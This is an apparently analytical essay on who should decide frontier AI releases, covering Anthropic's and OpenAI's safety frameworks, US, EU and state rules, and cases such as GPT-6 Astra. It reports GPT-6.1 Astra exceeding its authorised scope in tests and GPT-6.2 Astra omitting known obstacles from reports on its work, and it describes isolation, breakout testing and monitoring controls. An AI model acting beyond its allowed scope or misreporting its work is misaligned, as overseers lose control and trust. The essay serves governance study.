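| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
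| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that its risks are contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

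Anthropic's two firm promises to wait do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is when it would be under the most pressure to launch. It would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and it promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do. The two promises to wait also depend on evidence about competitors' unreleased models, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack enough information to know whether those promises apply.

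OpenAI dealt with the same problem by adding an exception to a rule. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm this rigorously. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

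OpenAI's clause is easier to check because OpenAI has to announce when it uses the clause, whereas Anthropic may simply conclude that neither of its two situations applies. But under the collective action argument, either company could end up with weak safeguards by always staying just slightly safer than its most careless competitor, if that competitor's safeguards are very weak. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI makes the assessment itself, and does so when a competitor has just released a product.

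### Whether the earlier promises were firm

Researchers at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, gave the new policy a qualified welcome in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow. They valued the added transparency but noted that it still relies largely on the company's own reporting. They also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything in return. In their view, whether the update does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

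Others asked whether Anthropic had broken its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that some people will be upset by the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast". According to the post, Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones, although readers could easily think the policy was more binding than that. Anthropic could amend its policy, but its explicit exception in 2023 was for extreme emergencies, which are much more serious than a competitor making weaker promises.

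The LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* turned to what advocates of if-then commitments had meant all along. In his Carnegie paper, Karnofsky discusses escape clauses and expects most of the benefit to come through government policy, which suggests that he never counted on one company pausing alone. A commenter accepted this but argued that it would be odd to read the paper's promise to delay "if needed" as containing an unspoken exception for when other developers are not delaying. The discussion also quotes a later passage in which Karnofsky worries that only responsible developers would keep such commitments.

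Both readings are defensible, which is a problem for the old policy. Much of the public credit a company gets for a pledge comes from people who take the pledge at face value, so the company should state any exception just as prominently. Version 3.4 is better in this respect because the policy itself sets out the competitive conditions.

Anthropic also replies that non-binding goals can still make staff do the work. Under its new policy, it publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of non-binding targets, and grades its own progress against them. One target was to build an internal system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished this on 6 October, almost three months early. However, Anthropic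 judged the result itself, and it had said it was moderately confident of reaching the goal. Non-binding goals will face a harder test when one of them conflicts with a launch.

### A threshold crossed in November 2026

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much judgement a numerical rule can still require. The threshold is crossed if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. In July 2026 Anthropic added that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

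METR then examined the company's internal data and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic defines its baseline somewhat differently, but with a range this wide, the true rate could be above or below a threshold of two. This supports Anthropic's point that fixed thresholds rarely settle the matter.

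The company's own judgement may not be the best substitute. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that, five days after METR's review, Anthropic stated in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. According to the system card for its newest released model, dated the day before the filing, that model had not crossed the threshold, though Anthropic called this assessment uncertain.

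Outsiders can check little of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are credible. But the case for judgement depends on people being able to hold a company to account for its decisions, which they cannot do if they are not allowed to see its reasoning.

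Later that month, Anthropic gave supporters of accountable judgement a better example by slowing down, evidently without a fixed rule that required it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that chief executive Dario Amodei had announced a delay in the initial training of the company's next model, from November to January at the earliest. The company had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay, and that it had let staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

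Leaving the decision to accountable judgement also lets a developer decide how much slowing is enough. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, although Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. Amodei regards it as an experiment and a first step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He says Anthropic would stop, however, if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. As thezvi objects, he does not explain how the company would find that out.

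Anthropic does not argue that it should always rely on its own judgement. In version 3.4 it suggests that third parties should probably decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

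## The case for placing the decision outside the company

A company earns money from releasing a model and bears only part of the harm if the release goes badly. Supporters of outside control conclude that the company should not be the only judge of whether the model is safe. They also argue that a developer that delays a release alone loses customers to competitors, and that common rules would remove this penalty for caution.

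The argument about caution starts from the same collective action problem that led Anthropic to drop its pause pledge. Suppose two developers would each lose $5 billion by delaying a launch alone, but only $1 billion if both delayed. If each thinks the extra safety is worth $2 billion, neither will delay alone, but both would accept a rule requiring both to delay.

OpenAI says its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models set it back competitively, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. It also argues that a developer that slows down alone cannot know whether the others are doing the same, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports. Dario Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart,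 Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He also argues that one company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

The conflict of interest and the penalty for caution need different remedies. An independent auditor hired by one company would reduce the conflict of interest, but the company would still lose ground to its competitors while it waited for the audit. Only a rule that also binds those competitors would remove this disadvantage.

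### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, giving federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model" (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who would get it early.

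The 30 days come before the release to those partners, which may happen well before the general release. Trump also specified that this part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit. The order does not list the possible outcomes of a review or specify what happens when the 30 days end.

The agencies' deadline fell at the start of August. That week Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, criticised the whole arrangement in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). She wrote that the White House intended to keep the framework secret. The government had meanwhile been operating informally, without published criteria or defined timelines, and had already affected two companies' models.

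One was GPT-5.6, which OpenAI opened to users through a two-week gated rollout. About 100 organisations were on an approved access list by early August, and nobody had published the criteria for joining it. In the other, much more drastic case, the administration applied export controls in June to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, forcing the company to remove them from public access. The suspension lasted 19 days by De Mooy's count (other accounts give 18), and customers learned without warning that the government could cut off a critical supplier. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the result "de facto licensing" under a framework that was voluntary in name only.

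The two cases show that the US government can hold back or remove a frontier model without a licensing law, but they are poor evidence of how well it makes such decisions. Without published criteria or findings, an outsider cannot tell whether the suspension prevented an attack or only left Anthropic's customers without service for nearly three weeks.

### De Mooy's proposal

De Mooy thinks it is reasonable in principle for the government to review frontier models before release, as it has long done with other technologies that have both civilian and military uses. Her complaint is about procedure. She proposes that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer five questions about any review framework:

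| Question | What De Mooy asks for |
|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Unclassified categories of capability, a standard of evidence and a stated process, so that a developer can predict a review before training ends |
| How long can the review last? | A maximum period, a closed set of outcomes and release if the period runs out |
| Who gets early access? | Published criteria for choosing the approved organisations |
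| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | A written explanation with narrow redactions, a stated path out of the restriction and an appeal to another government authority |
| What will the public be told? | Yearly figures on reviews, their length and their outcomes; summaries for Congress; prompt notice of any restriction |

The government would have to end each review with one of five determinations:

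- proceed;
- proceed with conditions;
- limited deployment;
- a bounded delay pending additional evidence;
- restriction under an identified legal authority.

Each decision would need written reasons tied to published standards. The order gives the government no power to compel a developer, so officials who wanted to impose a restriction would have to find that power in another law. They could still do what they did to Anthropic, but they would have to name the law and defend their reasons on appeal.

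De Mooy also wants consequences for a reviewing authority that fails to report. The authority would have to notify an inspector general or Congress and keep a public log of any waivers or extensions. If the failures continued, the whole scheme would lapse or need reauthorisation. This is an expiry condition for the regulator, which developers have no reason to include in their own policies.

De Mooy bases her answer to the need for secrecy on export controls. For decades, the US government published technical limits, such as the key length at which encryption software came under control, but kept its assessment methods classified. Companies could work out their obligations without learning how the government tested their products. A public threshold for AI would have to be more complicated. Lawmakers have often used training computation, setting the threshold at 10²⁶ operations in several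 American proposals and 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act. De Mooy accepts this only as a first screen, because better algorithms can produce more capable models with the same computation, and a small amount of further training can add abilities without taking a model over the threshold.

*The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would address part of this problem by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. This would catch a developer that splits one large project into stages, but not a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations that becomes much better at hacking after another 10²⁴, because the total would be only 9.1 × 10²⁵. De Mooy would therefore add tests for dangerous capabilities, check for significant changes after training, and consider how widely and in what form the developer releases the model.

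Even then, her five determinations apply to one model at a time. She acknowledges that more of the risk now comes from systems in which several models call one another, share memory and use tools. She thinks the government should at least commit to reviewing those systems too.

### When the review period runs out

Under De Mooy's default, the developer may release the model if officials have not decided by the end of the period. To continue the restriction, a government has to invoke a legal power and explain why. Under the opposite default, an agency could ban a model by doing nothing, and the developer would have no decision to appeal.

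The main argument against her default is that reviewers often run out of time for reasons unrelated to the model's safety. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework that would also let a developer release a model if its evaluation was late. Developers would have to submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests them, but CAISI could not block a release. The institute points out that this requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. It may not, since Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that fast development and soaring computing costs were straining safety evaluators just as models became harder to measure.

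The better default for a model whose review has overrun depends on the chance that the model is too dangerous to release and the harm from each possible mistake. Let *p* be that chance, *H* the harm from releasing a dangerous model, and *D* the harm from holding back a safe one. The expected harm is *p* × *H* for release by default and (1 − *p*) × *D* for restriction by default. If *H* is 100 times *D*, release by default has the lower expected harm only while *p* is below about 1%.

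If one model in 200 is too dangerous, the average risk is 0.5%, which favours release. But reviews of worrying models probably take longer. If 20 of the 200 reviews overrun and the dangerous model is among them, *p* rises to 5% for those 20, and restriction becomes a much better default. These figures are invented, but they show why the default should not be based on the risk of a typical model.

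Each default also gives someone a reason to delay. If a model is released when the agency misses its deadline, the developer can benefit from providing access late or answering questions slowly. An agency can leave a politically awkward case undecided if missing the deadline keeps the model restricted. The invented Tarn Labs rule, which keeps a restriction in place when the signatories miss their deadline, is easier to defend because Tarn itself loses money when its reviewers are slow, whereas a government agency loses nothing comparable.

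De Mooy's "bounded delay" makes release by default considerably safer, since reviewers who need more evidence can say so before the deadline. The default then applies only if they make no decision. But this works only if the agency has the power to order a delay, which it lacks under a voluntary framework. The review period should also start when the developer gives full access, and pause while reviewers wait for the developer's answer.

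Even with these repairs, the right default depends on the release. Release by default is reasonable for a limited hosted release to vetted customers, because the developer can withdraw it if a late review finds a problem. For published weights, the restriction should stay in place until someone decides.

### European and state law

The European Union leaves the initial decision to the developer but can intervene afterwards. Companies can voluntarily follow its code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the code's safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. METR based its sample framework on this chapter, so a company that has signed the code follows much the same steps. It may proceed only if it finds the overall risk acceptable, with a safety margin.

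A company must send the European Commission's AI Office a report on the model and keep the report up to date, but it doesn't need to wait for approval before releasing the model. The Commission checks compliance afterwards, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the provider to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

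That is large enough to influence a launch decision. But the company is still the first to judge whether the risk is acceptable, so the Commission may have to act after the model has reached millions of users. Intervening after release works well for a hosted model with a fault that appears gradually. It is much less useful if one early misuse could cause a catastrophe, or if the developer has published the weights.

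California's SB 53 gives a company's own safety rules some legal force. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and must review their risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework. But a developer can still rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and a justification, and it does not need the state's approval to release a model. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the state's choices in implementing the law to affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

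Like Anthropic, OpenAI has a separate document for the regulator, the Frontier Governance Framework it published in May (OpenAI, 2026). It kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its decisions, including internal practices that go beyond the law. A state that enforced only the legal document might be able to do little about a breach of the stricter one. New York's RAISE Act will add disclosure duties in a second state from January 2027, but Anthropic argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone is no longer enough and that governments need a larger role.

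### The September accord and the proposals of 30 November

After the August deadline, the White House's next step was also voluntary. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which cannot be enforced in court. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

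The accord also encourages companies to accept embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Amodei had called for this earlier that month, in the essay whose sequel was published on 30 November. Anthropic made the commitment on its own, OpenAI matched it, and by November Anthropic had started working with such evaluators. The commentator thezvi praises both pledges but thinks the companies have given evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Even with full access, an embedded evaluator can find and report a problem but cannot stop a release.

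OpenAI and Amodei published broader proposals within hours of each other on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on common standards and show they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. The limits could rise as safety techniques and people's abilities improved. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* adds that OpenAI wants the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor what models do.

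Amodei proposes legislation for frontier developers only. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on AI systems building their own successors, and thresholds that tie progress in capability to progress in safety. He wants companies to assess risks before releasing a new frontier model, and also whenever they start training it or using it internally. Under his plan, authorities could also block an unacceptably risky model through clear procedures, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

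| | OpenAI's proposal | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds | Developers, by agreement | A qualified agency, under a law |
| Who tests the models | Not specified | Government agencies or licensed third parties |
| Waiting period | None specified | 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to build its successors, extendable by an agency; safety work is exempt |
| If a developer falls short | Not specified | Authorities can block training, internal use or release |
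| Level of the first threshold | Not specified | Not specified |

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Lower is better. If a model gives the correct words probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). For two words with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4. Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, Diario TI reports.

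It would also have missed Osprey 2's gain from the coding tool, because the model itself did not change. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other evaluations, and a release decision would have to depend mostly on those.

Amodei's proposal does more to remove the penalty for caution, because every frontier developer under the law would face the same rules. OpenAI's depends on all of them agreeing and keeping their word, and it gives no way to check that they do. But Amodei's thresholds are unfinished too. Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, objects in Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* that nobody can enforce a block on models above a capability threshold until suitable measures of capability exist. This is a good objection to the thresholds but a weaker one to mandatory testing, because a tester who finds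 that a model gives working help with a biological weapon can recommend blocking it without a general measure of capability.

Amodei would also keep companies liable for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, even if they complied with the new law. Without that liability, a developer could treat government approval as the end of its own responsibility. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas.

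### Political discretion and weak legal powers

Moving the decision to the government replaces one conflict of interest with another. An administration may want faster releases to stay ahead of China, or may use a review to punish a company it dislikes. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees significant potential for abuse in the White House's current approach. It argues that even a vetting system set up by Congress would need to give public reasons for each restriction and allow appeals. The Center for American Progress, which usually favours more regulation than Cato does, also objects to the approach's secrecy and lack of explicit authority from Congress. Their agreement suggests that the objection is not only about whether AI needs regulating.

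Secrecy makes this problem worse. Days after Trump signed the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, De Mooy writes. Officials have good reason to hide a technique for attacking a power grid, but it is much harder to see why they should hide how long a review took or how it ended. Those facts would let outsiders notice if one company's models always waited longer than its competitors'.

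A separate weakness is that the review has no legal force. A developer can decline it, though it may worry about what the government will do next. In May, before the order, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) suggested ways to make a review enforceable immediately. The government could require a completed evaluation and approval for release as a condition of federal contracts. It could also use the Defense Production Act, which gives it powers over industry for national defence, to make companies report on cyber and weapons risks. The contract condition would affect only companies that want federal business, and a duty to report does not by itself stop a release.

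Some critics think even a binding review would be too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Desai, by contrast, suspects that leading companies want barriers they can define themselves to keep out cheaper Chinese competitors. Amodei's plan partly addresses this concern by having an agency set the thresholds, but the agency would probably depend on the leading companies for much of its technical knowledge.

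Federal legislation has largely stalled. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and could pass a bill, but the White House may not welcome it (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

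## Which outcomes should a review be allowed to reach?

Whoever decides on a release, inside or outside a company, needs to know which outcomes are allowed. Published documents often mix the answers to three separate questions: whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, whether the safeguards are good enough for the planned release, and who gets the model and in what form. A list that offers "critical risk", "more safeguards needed" and "vetted customers only" as alternatives is muddled, because all three can be true of one model.

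A rating restricts a release only if a rule connects it to a verdict on safeguards and a mode of release. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days after rating it "Critical", although that rating sounds like a reason to refuse.

### The outcomes that companies list

The table compares the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework with the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

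| | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Finding about capability | Threshold crossed; not crossed; deeper research needed | Critical; high; moderate or lower |
| Verdict on safeguards | Sufficient, so recommend deployment; more evaluation needed; insufficient, so recommend other conditions or stronger safeguards | Approve; request more testing or information; require more mitigations or improvements |
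| Mode of release | No fixed list; leaders decide "go" or "no-go" on the deployment that staff propose | Internal deployment; limited deployment; controlled deployment; closed release; open release |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews a model in two rounds. In the capability round, it receives the results of automated tests. OpenAI chooses in advance which scores suggest that a model may have crossed the capability threshold. If the model stays below those scores, the group may conclude that it has not crossed the threshold. If the evidence is unclear, the group can ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. OpenAI introduces these options with "these can include", so the list is not exhaustive.

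In the round on safeguards, the group has three options, none of which is to refuse release outright. When it finds the safeguards insufficient, it recommends changes that would make the release acceptable, and OpenAI wants its recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The company's leaders can still decide "no-go", but the advice they get will usually be about how to release the model, so refusing will look like a departure from that advice.

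Meta's three options are similar, with separate measures for a model that reaches its critical threshold and cannot be made safe enough. Meta also uses the same risk scale before and after safeguards. A model still rated "high" with every safeguard in place is a much bigger problem than one rated "high" without them, which may be quite ordinary, so a rating means little unless Meta also specifies whether it applies before or after safeguards.

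Meta is clearer about modes of release. A controlled deployment gives the model to a limited percentage of a product's users before it becomes broadly available, and an open release makes the weights public. Staff state the planned mode before testing starts and choose tests to suit it.

A controlled deployment gets a lighter review than a full release. Meta does a preliminary assessment if the model is reasonably likely to be more capable than earlier ones in a dangerous area. It publishes the findings later, with the closed or open release. Limiting the percentage of users works well against harms that grow with the number of users, but less well against rare, severe misuse. If 100 people would misuse a model badly and Meta gives it to a random 1% of users, the chance that at least one of the 100 gets it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

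Amazon's review ends in a go/no-go decision, which is about as restricted as a list of outcomes can be. In any go/no-go decision, however, the difficult choices are made in the proposal, because approving a hosted service for vetted customers is very different from approving the publication of weights. As of 2024, Google DeepMind chose its safeguards case by case. It has since added manipulation and misalignment to its framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an advocacy group's comparison of AI companies. These additions require reviewers to make more findings but do not necessarily give them more outcomes to choose from.

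OpenAI's list may soon be out of date. In August the company said its framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building, as Constantin reported. It does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by early December, and it rated GPT-6.2 Astra using the existing High and Critical levels.

### OpenAI's three-stage review

In the three-stage process that OpenAI described on 18 November 2026, each safety review covers the model and its safeguards. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release if the evidence falls short.

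| Stage | Main protections | What OpenAI tests or checks | If the evidence falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolation and monitoring | Whether models can break out of the isolated environment | OpenAI can stop the training |
| Internal deployment | Alignment, classifiers that block dangerous requests, monitoring | Alignment, and how easily staff can monitor the model | The model stays in isolation |
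| External deployment | Alignment, classifiers, investigation of suspicious users | More alignment and safety tests, automated attacks, outside testing for the most capable models | OpenAI holds back the release |

OpenAI relies mostly on isolation during research because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Staff can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds through a central system called Control Room. If Control Room fails, the output stops too. Restriction is a good default here because an unnecessary stop wastes some research time but does not cut off customers.

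One advantage of the stages is that they define "delay". A model that fails a review stays at its current stage, with the same protections, so the reviewers do not have to invent an arrangement for it.

However, staying at the same stage is not always safe. OpenAI describes the move out of isolation as a major change in risk, because of what a model can then reach inside the company. Keeping a model internal deals with misuse by customers, but if reviewers worry that the model ignores its instructions, the company's own systems may be one of the worst places to leave it. They would need to be able to send it back to isolation as well as decline to promote it.

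In July, the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. The tests OpenAI described in November take place before the model leaves isolation, so they at least partly address this criticism.

### GPT-6 Astra

Astra was the first test of OpenAI's rules for the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capabilities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), this was a preliminary assessment, and the company had not yet classified the model. OpenAI paused the less secure work on Astra and continued testing.

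The published list included continued testing, as the "deep dive" option. OpenAI's rule on safeguards during development also gave it a basis for the restrictions, because the rule covers models that it expects to become Critical. But the list did not specify which work could continue while the group gathered more evidence, so OpenAI worked this out during the case. By 18 August it required its strictest controls for all work involving Astra, and a significant number of training and evaluation jobs were still waiting to move to secure environments. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work in the move.

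On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Both this finding and its consequence were on the list. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework did not include such a standard, and its detailed examples cover only the High level. OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical.

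Astra became Critical before OpenAI published that update. OpenAI can reply that its September announcement supplied the missing standard by setting out the safeguards that critical capabilities require, and so met the condition for ending the halt. But OpenAI used one post to announce the rating, the required safeguards and its verdict that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, so outsiders had no earlier standard to compare them with.

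The rollout began on 3 September with selected organisations, and OpenAI still reserved the full cyber abilities for testers. This approach was compatible with the framework, which lists gradual release to wider groups and restricted access for trusted users as examples of safeguards. However, OpenAI wrote those examples for models at the High level.

So OpenAI used outcomes from its list throughout, but for this case it devised both the restrictions that applied while the rating was uncertain and the standard that a Critical model had to meet. The restrictions were stricter than the "deep dive" option, which calls only for more research. The standard deserves more suspicion, because OpenAI could no longer release the model without one. It may well have been a good standard, but a company in this position would have been tempted to write one that its model could pass.

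### GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that month, OpenAI shelved the October release of Astra's next version. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

OpenAI's rules already included holding the model back as a possible outcome. The Safety Advisory Group can find safeguards insufficient, and the leaders can decide "no-go". The reported reason also fits the rules, because a model that goes beyond its authorised scope undermines one of the claims OpenAI may rely on when it reviews safeguards against a misaligned model. That claim is that the model consistently follows instructions, even vague ones.

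The rules set no date by which OpenAI must revisit the delay and no conditions for reopening the question. De Mooy's "bounded delay", one of the five determinations she proposes for government reviews, would at least require a time limit. OpenAI went on to release GPT-6.2 Astra, and if GPT-6.1 never comes out, the delay will have become a refusal that no one decided on.

This might not matter, because GPT-6.2 Astra went through its own review. But outsiders would like to know whether OpenAI fixed the fault in GPT-6.1 or whether the later model has it too. The system card's summary, as thezvi quotes it, compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra. It reports similar results on most alignment tests, although the newer model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. A comparison with GPT-6.1, the model OpenAI held back, would have been more informative.

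Under its disclosure rules, OpenAI promises to publish test results and its reasons for "major deployments", which leaves out models it decides not to deploy. Meta also ties its reports mainly to releases. A refusal is therefore likely to leave a thinner public record than an approval, although refusals are the best evidence that a company's reviews can stop a launch. Companies could fix this with little effort by publishing a short decision record whenever they withhold a model that had reached its final review.

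### Acting before the finding is certain

When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, it made a precautionary designation, which means treating a model as though it has crossed a threshold, at least for some purposes, before the evidence is conclusive. OpenAI had taken the same approach in 2025, when its models began to show advanced biology skills. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that in December of that year the company was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk.

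Precautionary designations are attractive mainly because they stop a developer from benefiting from weak tests. If safeguards are required only after someone has proved that a model is dangerous, a developer that tests badly can release sooner. A precautionary designation requires safeguards until someone has shown that the model is not dangerous, which gives the developer a reason to test well.

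Precautionary designations also have practical effects long before release. After the August finding, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all uses of Astra involving tools. The system checks every token (a word or part of a word) that the model produces and sends possible problems to automated investigators. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Pausing jobs was probably a greater burden on OpenAI than the monitoring, since the company reported significant costs and delays to its frontier research.

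"Cannot rule out" is a poor standard on its own, though, because nobody can completely rule out a dangerous ability, so reviewers need a probability. Suppose a developer makes a precautionary designation whenever it puts the chance that a model has crossed the threshold at 5% or more. For models at exactly 5%, about 19 in 20 designations would be unnecessary, even if the estimates were perfectly calibrated. That many unnecessary designations is reasonable when the safeguard is extra monitoring and the possible harm is a catastrophic cyberattack, but much more burdensome when the safeguard is a complete halt.

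More worryingly, a developer can use a precautionary designation to avoid making a final one. Astra was "preliminary" for 25 days, during which OpenAI applied strict controls but did not have to announce the complete halt it had attached to a Critical rating. Nothing suggests that OpenAI delayed the rating for this reason, and it eventually made the rating. But another developer could remain uncertain for a year. A precautionary designation should therefore have a deadline, after which the developer treats the model as having crossed the threshold unless its tests show otherwise.

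The designation also has to specify the type of risk. thezvi doubts that GPT-6.2 Astra deserved a Critical rating for biology, but isn't confident about this and would worry more if the model weren't already rated Critical for cybersecurity. The cybersecurity rating is some reassurance, because protecting the weights and monitoring the model help against both risks. But a filter that blocks requests for hacking tools doesn't stop requests for help with a biological virus.

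### For and against a closed list

Astra's case supports a closed list in one respect, because it shows that a list makes exceptions visible even when it does not prevent them. OpenAI had written down that it would halt development at the Critical level, so anyone could ask in September what had ended the halt and when OpenAI had written the standard for ending it.

The case also shows what can go wrong when the listed outcome is too blunt. A complete halt in August would also have stopped safety research on Astra, and perhaps the tests that settled its rating. Pausing the insecure work and moving the safety work first was probably better. Reviewers who can respond to a finding only with a drastic measure may also become reluctant to make the finding. They may persuade themselves that the model falls just short of the threshold, and the record will then contain a permitted outcome based on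 a wrong rating.

Adding more outcomes helps with this, but only up to a point, because "approve with conditions" covers almost anything if the reviewers can choose any conditions. A developer could approve a release on condition that it finishes the tests next month, and the list of outcomes would technically still be closed. To prevent this, the developer also has to fix some minimum conditions, such as finishing all the capability tests before any outside customer gets the model.

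A developer does not need a separate outcome for every possible case. Suppose its reviewers can answer "yes", "no" or "unclear" to two questions: whether the model has crossed the threshold, and whether the safeguards for that threshold are sufficient. This gives nine combinations. If the developer treats an unclear capability finding as "yes" and an unclear safeguard verdict as "no", only four remain:

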